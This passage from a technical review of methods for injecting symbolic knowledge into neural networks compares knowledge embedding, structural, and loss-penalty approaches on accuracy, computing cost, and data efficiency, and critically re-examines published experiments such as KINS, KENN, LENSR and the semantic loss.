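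Many current applications of language models search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and put them in the prompt. This resembles knowledge embedding in that the knowledge arrives as input, the model turns it into vectors, and an editor can change it without retraining. But the passages are usually free text, while injected knowledge is required to be in a formal language. A knowledge graph meets this requirement, even if the program writes the triples it retrieves as sentences.

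An entity vector can reflect hundreds of facts in a fixed number of values, but a person can't read those facts from it. With a prompt, a person can see exactly what the model received, but each fact takes up space and the search may miss the relevant one. An ordinary prompt also lacks a mechanism like K-BERT's visible matrix to keep an irrelevant passage from affecting the answer.

### Turning a formula into a vector

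Logic formulas can have embeddings too. *Embedding Symbolic Knowledge into Deep Networks* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces LENSR, a method for embedding rules such as "if a person is wearing glasses, the glasses are inside the outline of the person". LENSR compiles the formula into the kind of logical circuit that the semantic loss uses. It treats the circuit as a graph whose nodes are statements and connectives, and adds one node linked to all the others. A graph convolutional network with separate weights for each type of node processes this graph, and the added node's final vector represents the formula.

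To give this vector a logical meaning, Xie and colleagues also embed assignments, which are lists of which statements are true and which are false. Training places a formula F closer to an assignment that satisfies it than to one that does not. With q for the embedding and m for a margin, the loss is

max(0, ‖q(F) − q(satisfying)‖² − ‖q(F) − q(violating)‖² + m)

This is the version in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021). The original paper prints the two distances the other way round, which contradicts its stated aim. Two further terms reflect the structure of the circuit. Inputs of an "and" never share a statement, so training pushes their vectors to be perpendicular. Only one input of an "or" can be true at a time, so training pushes their vectors to sum to a vector of ones.

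Xie and colleagues then tested how well a small network could predict from the two vectors whether an assignment satisfied a formula. It was correct for 90% of cases with three variables and little nesting, 83% with three variables and more nesting, and 72% with six variables and more nesting. An ordinary program can check any of these cases without error, so the embedding loses a good deal of the logic even for short formulas, but it provides a smooth distance that gradient descent can minimize.

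They used this distance to train a network to name the relation between two objects in a photograph. The embedding never enters this network as input. Instead, a penalty measures the squared distance between the vector of the rules for the image and a vector computed from the predictions, so the method also belongs to loss constraining. The share of cases in which the recorded relation was among the network's top five answers rose considerably:

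| Training | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rules | 84.3% |
| Semantic loss | 84.8% |
| LENSR without separate weights or structural terms | 85.4% |
| Full LENSR | 92.8% |

Xie and colleagues think the semantic loss helped so little because the thousands of statements made it grow towards infinity. Most of LENSR's gain came from the separate weights and the structural terms. The penalty only roughly measures how well predictions satisfy the rules. Training places satisfying assignments nearer to the formula than violating ones, but not at distance zero, so the penalty can keep changing predictions that already satisfy the rules. According to *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021), LENSR may also miss connections between rules because it builds a separate graph for each formula. Later work joined all the formulas in one graph.

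### When the predictor ignores the vectors

Knowledge embedding can handle far more facts than the rule-based methods. Bordes and colleagues trained TransE on 17.5 million facts about a million entities. When they removed one entity from a fact that TransE had not seen, it ranked the correct entity in its top ten, out of the million, 34% of the time. The graph did not need to be complete or free of contradictions. Adding facts about known entities does not lengthen the vectors or slow the predictor.

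As with any knowledge that enters only as input, however, the predictor remains free to ignore or contradict the facts behind the vectors. The slope of its loss shows why. Suppose a network computes p = σ(w · x + u · k), where x holds a patient's measurements, k is the vector of a drug, and σ is the curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a recorded answer t, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights u is

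(p − t) · k

If the measurements alone give predictions close to the recorded answers, p − t is near zero and training barely changes u. If the recorded answers contradict the graph, the same slope changes u so that the network uses k in a way that contradicts the graph.

Injected facts can therefore be ineffective either because the embedding misrepresents the graph or because the predictor does not use an accurate embedding. The embedding's own score can reveal the first fault without the predictor. On a Freebase subset with 14,951 entities, TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten for only 42.7% of a sample of facts from its own training data. This figure probably exaggerates the problem by counting other correct answers as errors, but a predictor given these vectors would still not have received the whole graph. Other checks test whether the top answers are at least of the right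 type, for example whether everything that metformin supposedly "treats" is a disease.

A researcher can test whether a predictor uses the vectors by keeping a patient's measurements fixed and replacing the drug's vector with that of a very different drug. If the predictions hardly change, they barely depend on the vectors, and a more accurate embedding would not help. If they do change, the network may still be using the vectors only as labels that distinguish one drug from another. A comparison with random vectors can detect this.

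Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ERNIE show how much can depend on the predictor's training. They removed the entity vectors and the extra pre-training exercise in turn:

| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| BERT | 84.9% |
| ERNIE without the extra exercise | 85.6% |
| ERNIE without entity vectors | 85.8% |
| ERNIE | 88.3% |

The TransE vectors alone improved on BERT by 0.7 points, the exercise alone by 0.9, and the two together by 3.4. The vectors were therefore useful mainly after the model had practised a task that required them.

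## Which approach predicts more accurately, and at what computing cost?

The most direct comparison, *Symbolic knowledge injection meets intelligent agents* (Agiollo, Rafanelli and colleagues, 2023), covers structure constraining and loss constraining but not knowledge embedding. It tests KBANN and KINS, which build rules into a neural network's structure, and KILL, which penalises rule violations through a temporary layer. The choice of method had little effect on accuracy but clearly affected the computing resources required.

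### Three methods on three datasets

The first dataset holds 699 breast biopsies, each benign or malignant. The second holds 3,190 DNA sequences that may contain a splice junction. The third describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the network has to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Agiollo and colleagues used two thirds of each dataset for training and trained every network 30 times. The table gives the average accuracies:

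| Dataset | Baseline | KBANN | KILL | KINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | 94.53% | 95.45% | 94.63% | 94.29% |
| Splice junctions | 93.91% | 92.84% | 94.02% | 93.70% |
| Census income | 84.63% | 84.78% | 84.81% | 84.77% |

KBANN has the best result on the biopsies and the worst on the splice junctions. Only KILL beats the baseline on all three datasets, by at most 0.18 points. KBANN's lead of 0.92 points on the biopsies would amount to only two of the 233 test cases. Agiollo and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varied between runs, so readers cannot tell from the table which differences exceed chance. The figures are also labelled "train accuracy" in a note, so it is unclear whether they refer to training or test cases.

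Accuracy also depends on where the rules come from. Human experts wrote the rules for splice junctions. For the other two datasets, Agiollo and colleagues trained a predictor and used a program to extract rules from it, which gave twelve rules for the biopsies. Such rules restate patterns that another model already found in data, so they give a network little that it could not learn by itself. In the poker experiment, where the rules were exact and came from outside the data, KILL gained 1.6 points.

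Agiollo and colleagues designed the experiment to try out their measures of computing cost, not to rank the methods. They state that it is not a comprehensive evaluation of knowledge injection.

### Energy, memory and time

The next table shows how much each method changed the baseline's resource use, with a minus sign for a reduction. Agiollo and colleagues estimate memory by counting the arithmetic operations in one prediction, which is a better measure of computation than of storage.

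| Dataset | Method | Training energy (mWh) | Prediction energy (mWh) | Operations | Time per prediction (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | KBANN | 1.47 | 0.10 | −3,933 | 1.70 |
| | KILL | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |
| | KINS | 1.22 | 0.09 | 559 | 1.41 |
| Splice junctions | KBANN | 4.67 | 0.22 | 66,944 | 2.56 |
| | KILL | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| | KINS | 6.53 | 0.51 | 161,779 | 4.75 |
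| Census income | KBANN | 1.41 | 0.02 | 2,468 | 0.43 |
| | KILL | 0.70 | 0 | −4,200 | 0 |
| | KINS | 1.41 | 0.02 | 6,220 | 0.44 |

KILL uses extra energy in training because its layer evaluates the rules for every example. The designer then removes the layer, leaving an ordinary network that needs no extra computation to run. On the biopsies, this network has exactly the same layer sizes as the baseline, so the 0.35 milliseconds by which it appeared faster must be measurement noise. Since noise can be that large, the delays of 0.43 and 0.44 milliseconds on the census data are barely distinguishable from zero, but the delays on the splice junctions are real.

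KILL needed 4,200 fewer operations than the baseline on the census data because its network was smaller, which again had nothing to do with the rules. Agiollo and colleagues chose the layer sizes separately for the baseline, KILL and KINS by trying combinations of 10, 50 and 100 neurons. They didn't do this for KBANN, because the rules determine its architecture. For the census data, they chose a third layer of 50 neurons for the baseline and 10 for KILL. Removing 40 neurons, each with 50 inputs and two operations per input, saves 4,000 operations, and the neurons' thresholds and outgoing connections account for the rest. KINS used the same smaller network as KILL but needed 6,220 more operations than the baseline, so its modules must have added about 10,400.

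Modules add the most computation on the splice junctions, where the rules contain dozens of conditions. Based on its layer sizes, the baseline needs about 50,000 operations per prediction. KINS adds another 162,000, which more than quadruples the total.

However, operation counts don't reliably predict speed. On the biopsies, KBANN needs far fewer operations than the baseline but takes 1.70 milliseconds longer. An ordinary layer is one large matrix multiplication, which hardware performs very efficiently, whereas a network built from rules can consist of many small steps that must run one after another. Agiollo and colleagues warn more generally that hardware runs sparse networks inefficiently.

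They also warn that poor results may be due to their software, which they wrote for correctness, not speed. Magnini repeats both the table and the warning in the 2026 thesis. Neither source gives the baseline's energy use or prediction time, so a delay of 1.41 milliseconds could be a small addition or a doubling. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to what a well-written program would need. The difference between the families is more dependable because it follows from how they work. A penalty requires computation only during training, while a module requires it at every prediction.

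### The splice-junction experiment

An earlier and more careful test of KINS also used the splice-junction data. A cell cuts pieces called introns out of a copied gene and keeps the rest, called exons. Each sequence in the dataset has 60 letters, 30 on either side of a possible boundary. About a quarter of the sequences have an intron–exon boundary in the middle, a quarter have an exon–intron boundary, and half have neither.

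One expert rule recognises an intron–exon boundary by particular letters next to it and by a stretch further back in which at least six of ten letters are C or T. The other demands an almost exact match with a nine-letter pattern around an exon–intron boundary. Both rules exclude sequences with certain three-letter combinations nearby. Magnini and colleagues first applied the rules without any network, and classified a sequence as "neither" if no rule applied to it:

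| Actual type | Classified as intron–exon | Classified as exon–intron | Classified as neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intron–exon | 295 | 0 | 473 |
| Exon–intron | 25 | 31 | 711 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 1,652 |

The rules classify 1,978 of the 3,190 sequences correctly, or 62.0%. Answering "neither" every time would be correct for 51.9%. The rules are usually right when they apply, but they miss most of the boundaries.

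For the main experiment, Magnini and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences at random for training, split them into ten parts, and trained ten networks, leaving out a different part each time. They averaged the ten networks' predictions on the other 2,190 sequences. They ran this whole procedure 30 times with KINS and 30 times without it.

| Type | Without rules | With KINS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
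| All | 94.45% | 94.73% | +0.28 |
| Intron–exon | 91.67% | 92.79% | +1.12 |
| Exon–intron | 92.73% | 92.49% | −0.24 |
| Neither | 96.54% | 96.67% | +0.13 |

Most of the gain is on intron–exon boundaries, where the expert rule finds 38% of the cases. The rule for exon–intron boundaries finds only 4%, and accuracy on them fell slightly. This makes it plausible that the rules caused the improvement. But the network without rules was already far more accurate than the rules, and the overall gain is about six sequences in 2,190.

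Magnini and colleagues report that the overall difference is statistically significant according to a t-test, meaning that a gap of 0.28 points would seldom arise by chance if the two methods were equally accurate on average. However, almost any gap, even a small one, can be significant with enough runs. With 30 runs per method, 0.28 points is significant at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.54 points. With 300 runs per method, it would be significant even with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Every run draws on the same 3,190 sequences, so more runs do not provide more evidence about other DNA.

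In the 2023 comparison, KINS did 0.21 points worse than its baseline on the same dataset. That experiment used more training data, tuned the layer sizes separately and did not average ten networks. If changes like these can reverse the effect, it is too small to guide a choice of method. Magnini and colleagues had also tried injecting the rules at several layers and reported the best result, an option the baseline did not have.

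KBANN did slightly worse than the plain network in both experiments. Magnini and colleagues attribute this to KBANN's layout, which follows the rules throughout, while KINS keeps an ordinary network that can adapt freely to the data. That freedom is useful when the rules miss most boundaries.

### KENN against a penalty

Larger differences appear when the rules contain information that the network otherwise lacks. Daniele and Serafini tested KENN on Citeseer, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. The network had to assign each paper to one of six topics. It received only the paper's words, while the rules stated that a paper and the papers it cites share a topic.

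They compared KENN with published results for two other methods. Semantic Based Regularization (SBR) penalises violations of fuzzy rules, so it belongs to loss constraining. Relational Neural Machines (RNM) resemble KENN in that they correct a network's predictions afterwards, but they do so by searching for the most probable combination of answers under all the rules at once. In one version of the task, no citations connected training papers with test papers. In the other, all papers belonged to one graph. The table shows the gain over a plain network in percentage points:

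| Share of papers used for training | SBR, separate graphs | RNM, separate graphs | KENN, separate graphs | SBR, one graph | RNM, one graph | KENN, one graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

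KENN's lead in the table is less impressive given its weaker baseline, which left more room for improvement. With 10% of the papers, the plain network was 54.4% accurate in the KENN experiments and 64.5% accurate in the SBR and RNM experiments. KENN reached 60.1% on separate graphs, still below the plain network in the SBR and RNM experiments. (This is a gain of 5.7 points, although the paper prints 4.8.) The SBR and RNM figures also come from only ten runs, whereas Daniele and Serafini averaged 500 for KENN because they found that results changed considerably from one set of ten runs to the next.

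SBR and RNM share a baseline, so they can be compared more directly. On separate graphs, RNM gained 3.5 points more than SBR with 10% of the papers and 0.6 points more with 90%. On one graph, the two never differed by more than 0.6 points. The results therefore favour correcting the outputs over penalising them, but only on separate graphs.

Daniele and Serafini suggest that KENN and RNM do better than SBR because they learn each rule's weight, whereas SBR's designer has to fix the weights in advance. Learned weights should help here because the rules have many exceptions. The rule for papers on artificial intelligence, for example, holds only about half the time.

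The difference in computation is the reverse of that between KILL and KINS. SBR leaves the network unchanged, so the network still cannot use citations. To use them for new papers, SBR and RNM must solve an optimisation problem at prediction time, while KENN needs only a single pass through its extra layer. A penalty avoids extra computation at prediction time only if the trained network receives all the information the rule requires.

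### One formula as a loss and as a layer

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer on 18 tasks, including Sudoku and image classification. On each task, both methods used the same formulas and the same underlying network, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the method.

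The semantic loss barely changed the F1 score on average, though it raised the score by 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku. It mainly made predictions comply with the formula more often, whereas the layer guarantees by design that every prediction complies. The layer's F1 score was within 0.03 of the plain network's on at least ten of the tasks. The largest visible exception is CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, where the plain network scored 0.52, the semantic loss 0.53 and the layer 0.35.

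These small differences seem to conflict with the layer's large gain in entirely correct Warcraft paths in 2022. The choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict, because the 2022 gain did not appear in the share of correct cells. If the 2026 scores also measure individual outputs, as seems likely from the figures, they can miss the same kind of improvement. The share of entirely correct routes is more useful to someone who needs a complete route.

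The benchmark mainly tests whether language models can write the formulas, but it also shows how sensitive the layer is to its set-up. On CIFAR-100, formulas logically equivalent to the expert's gave F1 scores 0.08 to 0.09 lower. On Sudoku, equivalent formulas written from less detailed instructions gave scores 0.23 to 0.49 lower. The reason may be that the formulas compiled to different circuits. These differences between versions of one method are larger than most differences between methods.

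The semantic loss and the layer can use the same compiled circuit, so both require computation to compile it and run it during training. After training, the layer still has to run the circuit for every case, while the semantic loss leaves an ordinary network that predicts without it.

### Why embeddings are missing

None of these experiments includes knowledge embedding, mainly because embedding methods take a different kind of knowledge as input. In Ciatto and colleagues' survey, embedding methods mostly take knowledge graphs, whereas structure-constraining methods mostly take propositional rules. A set of twelve rules about biopsies, for example, contains no drugs, diseases or other entities to turn into vectors. Agiollo and colleagues list 19 well-known injection methods, and all four that use embeddings take a knowledge graph and predict missing links in it.

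The measures and baselines differ too. Researchers score link prediction by how high the correct entity ranks among the candidates, which cannot be compared with accuracy on biopsies. A biopsy classifier can be tested against the same network without its rules, but TransE has no such baseline because it learns only from its graph. Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi found in *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* that even within this area, researchers usually test link prediction and logical reasoning on separate datasets.

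*Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Losses for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2026) compares supplying the same class hierarchy as a penalty in the loss with supplying it as extra links in the graph from which the models learn their vectors. On three knowledge graphs, every model trained with the penalty did significantly better than its baseline. The penalty generally required fewer parameters than the extra links, which add many new entities to the graph. The extra links reduced ComplEx's performance, possibly because most of the added entities were irrelevant to the links it had to predict.

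This comparison includes no structural method, and Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark includes no embedding method. No test of all three families on one task seems to exist yet, but class hierarchies would be a good basis for one because all three can encode them. For example, "Type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes" can become a penalty in the loss, a final layer that takes the maximum over subclasses, or a link in a graph used to produce vectors for the network's input.

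### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison should give all methods the same knowledge, and the Sudoku results suggest that even the formulas have to be written identically. The knowledge should also come from outside the training data. Rules extracted from a trained model can show whether injection works mechanically, but they show little about whether prior knowledge is useful.

Each run should also use the same training and test cases for every method. If two methods use different random samples, the choice of sample can affect accuracy more than the rules do, as the ten-point gap between the Citeseer baselines suggests. Baselines should be retrained rather than taken from published figures. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* found substantial inconsistencies between papers' results for the same baseline models on WN18RR, a standard graph for link prediction. It also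 criticises testing new methods on toy tasks designed around their strengths.

Architecture is harder to equalise. A loss penalty needs a more flexible network than KENN does, so using the same network for every method would favour one family. Structural methods also add neurons or weights, so part of their gain could come from size alone. A control with the same modules but scrambled rules would separate the effect of size from the effect of the rules.

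A practical solution is to let each method use the network that suits it, but give every method the same number of attempts to choose that network and all other settings, such as the weight of a penalty or the layer at which a module joins the network. Bortolotti and colleagues kept the weight of the semantic loss at 1 for all 18 tasks. Tuning it might have improved the results, since Xu and colleagues had needed very different weights for different tasks.

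Software can remove some of the remaining differences. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes a system that can move logic from the loss to the architecture with a few lines of code, leaving everything else unchanged. Its developers present their comparisons as a demonstration rather than as definitive answers. To compare computing requirements, such a system would also have to report the baseline's energy use and prediction time, because an extra millisecond is hard to interpret without them.

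## Does injected knowledge make up for scarce or faulty training data?

A rule can replace training examples because it excludes functions that the examples would otherwise have to exclude. Suppose a doctor records ten yes-or-no findings for each patient. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patients and, since a predictor can answer yes or no for each, 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. One labelled patient fixes one answer and halves the number of remaining functions. A rule such as "if findings a and b are both present, then yes" applies to a quarter of the possible patients, so it fixes 256 answers, as many as 256 different labelled patients would.

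Real networks need far fewer examples than this count suggests, because they apply what they learn from one patient to similar ones. A rule therefore saves only as many labels as the network would need to learn the same regularity by itself. If a dozen patients are enough, the rule saves a dozen labels, or none if the training data already include those patients. A wrong rule can do harm by excluding the right function, and correct data then have to undo that harm.

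### How far a rule narrows the choice

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) analyses mathematically how penalties can make up for scarce labels. Training minimises R + λV, where R is the network's error, meaning the average probability it gives to wrong answers, and V is the average probability it gives to answers that the rule forbids. Wang and colleagues prove that the network minimising this sum has a V of at most 1/λ plus the smallest V that any available network can reach. A larger λ leaves a smaller set of candidate networks, and choosing reliably from a smaller set takes fewer labels. Computing V requires no labels, so unlabelled inputs can narrow the set.

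Injected knowledge sometimes replaces only a small amount of training data. In one of their examples, a rule forbids one of the classes a linear classifier can choose. With ten classes, their formula lowers the bound on the classifier's complexity by at most 2.6%. Since this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the rule replaces at most about 5% of the labels.

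*Functional Regularization for Representation Learning* (2020) shows more generally that an extra loss term reduces the number of labelled samples needed only if few functions satisfy that term as well as the correct function does. *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks* (Yang and Ren, 2022) shows that, for very wide networks, knowledge of reasonable quality is equivalent to a certain number of labelled samples.

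The penalty also has a cost. If f₀ is the available network with the lowest error and f∞ the one with the lowest violation, the penalty can raise the error by up to

λ · (V(f₀) − V(f∞))

Training raises the error only if this lowers the violation, which cannot fall below V(f∞). Suppose a rule is wrong for 5% of patients and f₀ is always right, so that V(f₀) = 0.05 and V(f∞) = 0. Setting λ to 10 limits the violation to 10%, but in the worst case the error could rise by 50 percentage points. If the network is flexible enough to treat the exceptions separately, the error would rise by only 5 points. Wang and colleagues prove that even a rule without exceptions can cause the worst-case rise if the network is too simple to satisfy the rule and fit the data at the same time.

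In *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023) treat knowledge as a function in the same space as the unknown function that produced the data. They conjecture that knowledge helps more the closer it is to that unknown function. For test cases that differ from the training data, they conjecture that knowledge helps most when it is close to the test cases and the training data are far from them.

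They tested this with three clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. They represented the knowledge as a tighter set of idealised points for each class, which they shifted away from the data in steps of 0.25 up to a distance of 3.5. They then trained a small network on between 10 and 300 data points, with or without the idealised points. The results fit both conjectures. However, the knowledge was added as extra labelled training points, so the experiment mainly confirms that more data from the right place help. The distance is also hard to use in practice, because nobody knows the function behind real data before training.

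### A hundred labelled digits

Some of the largest gains from injection come from experiments with few labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits with 100 labelled images, ten for each digit, and used the remaining training images without labels. The semantic loss enforced the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. For comparison, they tried an entropy penalty, which rewards confident predictions but uses no logical formula.

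| Labels | No penalty | Entropy penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.5% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| All | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels. With 500 labels, accuracy reached 89.5%, close to the 89.9% that a plain network achieved with every label. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 77.1% to 81.8% with 4,000 labels, but this result comes from a single run.

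These gains come from combining the rule with tens of thousands of unlabelled images. The rule cannot be the main source, because a classifier that confidently labels every 3 as an 8 satisfies it perfectly. But to be confident about nearly all the images, a network has to draw class boundaries through regions that contain few of them, and these are often the right places. The entropy penalty has the same effect without using logic, and with 100 labels it achieves about nine tenths of the improvement.

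Xu and colleagues do not expect similar benefits from the method without a strong underlying network. They also tried self-training, which turns a network's confident predictions into new labels, but it lowered accuracy to 72.6%. They set aside 10,000 images for validation, so tuning could use a hundred times as many labels as training. Someone with only 100 labels could not tune the network this way.

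### Rules with more content

A later experiment by Ahmed and colleagues used rules that contain real information about the subject. The network had to find pairs of named things in a text and identify how they were related. The rules stated which types of things each relation can join. For example, an employment relation might join a person to an organisation but not to a date. The table shows F1 scores (%) on two collections, ACE05 (news and other general texts) and SciERC (scientific papers). "Fuzzy" is a penalty based on product logic.

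| Labels per relation | ACE05, no rules | ACE05, fuzzy | ACE05, semantic loss | SciERC, no rules | SciERC, fuzzy | SciERC, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 27.4 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 21.7 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
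| 50 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 36.8 | 12.3 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| 75 | 33.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 23.7 |

The table shows how many labels the rules replace. On ACE05, the network does about as well with the semantic loss and 10 labels per relation as it does without rules and with 25. On SciERC, it does slightly better with the semantic loss and 15 labels than without rules and with 75. Part of the gain again comes from unlabelled text, which the network without rules did not use.

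The gain is not largest when labels are scarcest. On ACE05 the semantic loss adds 7 points with 3 labels, 12 with 15 and 5 with 75. On SciERC it adds 4 points with 3 labels and 11 with 75. A network trained on three examples of a relation predicts so poorly that ruling out impossible answers still leaves mostly wrong ones. This kind of knowledge seems to need some data before it can help. Ahmed and colleagues report that the semantic loss beats the fuzzy penalty "across the board", but on SciERC the fuzzy penalty is slightly ahead with 3 and with 15 labels, in both cases by less than the variation between runs.

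### Completing Latin squares

A 10-by-10 Latin square contains each number from 1 to 10 once in every row and column. In *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2020) trained a network to add one entry to a partly filled square. The rules are exact and a solver can check every answer, so the experiment separates the effect of scarce data from that of faulty knowledge.

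A program created the training data by emptying 10,000 complete squares one cell at a time, in random order. Each removal gave an example, with the remaining square as the input and the removed entry as the correct answer. This produced about 730,000 examples, a quarter of which were reserved for testing. The network has 1,000 outputs, one for every combination of cell and number. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each output and 1 if the entry is still permitted, or 0 if it directly breaks a rule.

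Silvestri and colleagues compared networks trained with no rules, with the row rule alone and with both rules. They measured how often a solver could still complete the square after the network's suggestion. With all the data, using both rules noticeably improved the success rate, and the row rule alone provided about half of the improvement.

Two further tests reduced the training data. The first cut the number of examples to 300,000 and to 50,000. The network without rules became much worse, while the one with both rules lost little. The second test kept about 700,000 examples but produced them from only 1,000 or 100 complete squares, emptying each square many times in different orders. The gap between the networks was again large, and with 100 squares the network with both rules still showed only a limited drop. The second test is more informative for practice because it separates the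 number of examples from the amount of independent information in them. A company with 100 old timetables, for instance, can generate many examples from them without adding independent information.

The rules are so effective here because each label identifies only one good entry, whereas the penalty provides a target for all 1,000 outputs. Some of those targets are wrong, because an entry can break no rule at the moment and still make the square impossible to complete. The labels help correct these errors because they come from complete squares.

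A solver that knows both rules can complete the squares without a network. Silvestri and colleagues reply that a network can also learn unstated preferences from past solutions, such as which timetables the staff liked. Their squares contain no such preferences, so their experiments don't test this advantage.

### Learning the rule from the data instead

The few-label experiments above all use penalties. For structure constraining, *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* provides a learning curve from November 2026. A program called NeSySy generates random logical constraints together with data that satisfy them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a plain network that predicts each output independently:

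| Training examples | CCN+ layer | Solver repair | Sequential model, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8 | +5.3 | +8.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +6.1 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | −0.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The solver changes the fewest network outputs needed to satisfy the constraint. Its benefit falls by more than two thirds as the training set grows from 400 to 16,000 examples, as one would expect if the network gradually learns the constraint from the data. The CCN+ layer, which also guarantees that the outputs satisfy the constraint, barely helps with few examples and does harm with many.

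The best method receives no rules. It predicts the outputs one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. The plain network cannot represent such connections between outputs, so part of the solver's benefit comes from compensating for a weak baseline. The rules can still help, because the sequential model does not guarantee that its outputs satisfy them, and the solver could repair those outputs too. But a study that compares a knowledge-injected network only to a plain one can overstate how much data the knowledge replaces.

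The benefit also depends on how strict the constraint is. The plain network struggled most with moderately strict constraints, because loose ones exclude little and very strict ones leave so few possible answers that a network soon learns them from the data. The solver's gain follows the same pattern, falling from 3.9 points at the hardest setting to 1.6 at the strictest one shown.

### Missing, noisy and mislabelled data

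In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues (2024) deliberately damaged training data. They deleted up to 95% of the examples, added random noise of increasing strength to the inputs, or changed up to 90% of the labels to a wrong class. They used KINS, KILL and KBANN on the biopsy, splice-junction and census datasets, and trained every network 30 times at each level of damage.

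Their robustness score divides a network's accuracy after the damage by its accuracy without damage. It multiplies this ratio by the size of the damage, measured as the statistical distance between the damaged and original data, and averages the result over all damage levels. The table shows each injected network's score divided by the baseline network's score, so a value above 1 means greater robustness than the baseline.

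| Damage | Dataset | KINS | KILL | KBANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted examples | Biopsies | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| | Splice junctions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| | Census income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | Biopsies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| | Splice junctions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| | Census income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong labels | Biopsies | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| | Splice junctions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
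| | Census income | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

When training examples were deleted, the networks with injected knowledge scored higher in six of nine cases before rounding, but three of those six advantages were below half a percent. The clearest gains were on the biopsies, where only 23 of 466 training examples remained at the highest level of deletion. The census data are a poor test of scarcity because 1,628 people remained even after 95% of the examples were deleted, and accuracy stayed between about 83% and 85% throughout. When noise was added, the injected networks scored higher in three of nine cases, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

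KBANN's two extreme results on the splice junctions probably both arise because it starts out as a copy of the expert rules. When 90% of the labels were wrong, it kept nearly 70% accuracy, while the other networks fell to about 20%. The rules alone are correct for 62.0% of the sequences, so KBANN could reach roughly this level without learning anything useful from the labels. When the labels were correct but few, staying close to the rules hurt its accuracy, because the remaining examples could not make up for the boundaries that the rules miss.

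The 90% level is also a strange test of faulty data. With three classes, each sequence has a 10% chance of keeping its correct label and a 45% chance of getting each of the two wrong ones. Once more than two thirds of the labels are wrong, sequences get their correct label less often than either wrong one, so a network that learns these labels well must do worse than guessing. With two classes this happens at one half, and accuracy on the biopsies and the census data collapsed at about that point. Anyone who knew that 90% of the labels in a two-class file were wrong could correct most of them by swapping every label. A network scores well at this level by ignoring its data, whereas in most real files a much smaller share of the labels is wrong. Because the score gives the most weight to the heaviest damage, it is a poor measure of how well a network handles those milder cases.

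Rafanelli and colleagues conclude that penalty methods such as KILL tolerate wrong labels better. KILL scores above 1 for robustness on all three datasets, but the study's significance tests showed no difference in accuracy between it and the baseline (p-values between 0.74 and 1.0). The score can also rank the less accurate of two networks as more robust. For example, a network that falls from 80% to 68% accuracy keeps 85% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 95% to 76% keeps only 80%.

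### A data-efficiency score that measures accuracy

Agiollo and colleagues propose a direct measure of how much data a network needs. They define its data footprint as

footprint = e · B / a

where e is the number of passes through the training data, B the size of the data in bytes and a the accuracy that the network reaches. The data-efficiency gain of an injection method is the baseline's footprint minus the injected network's.

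If both networks train on the same data for the same number of passes, e and B are equal and the gain becomes

gain = e · B · (1/a₀ − 1/a₁) = e · B · (a₁ − a₀) / (a₀ · a₁)

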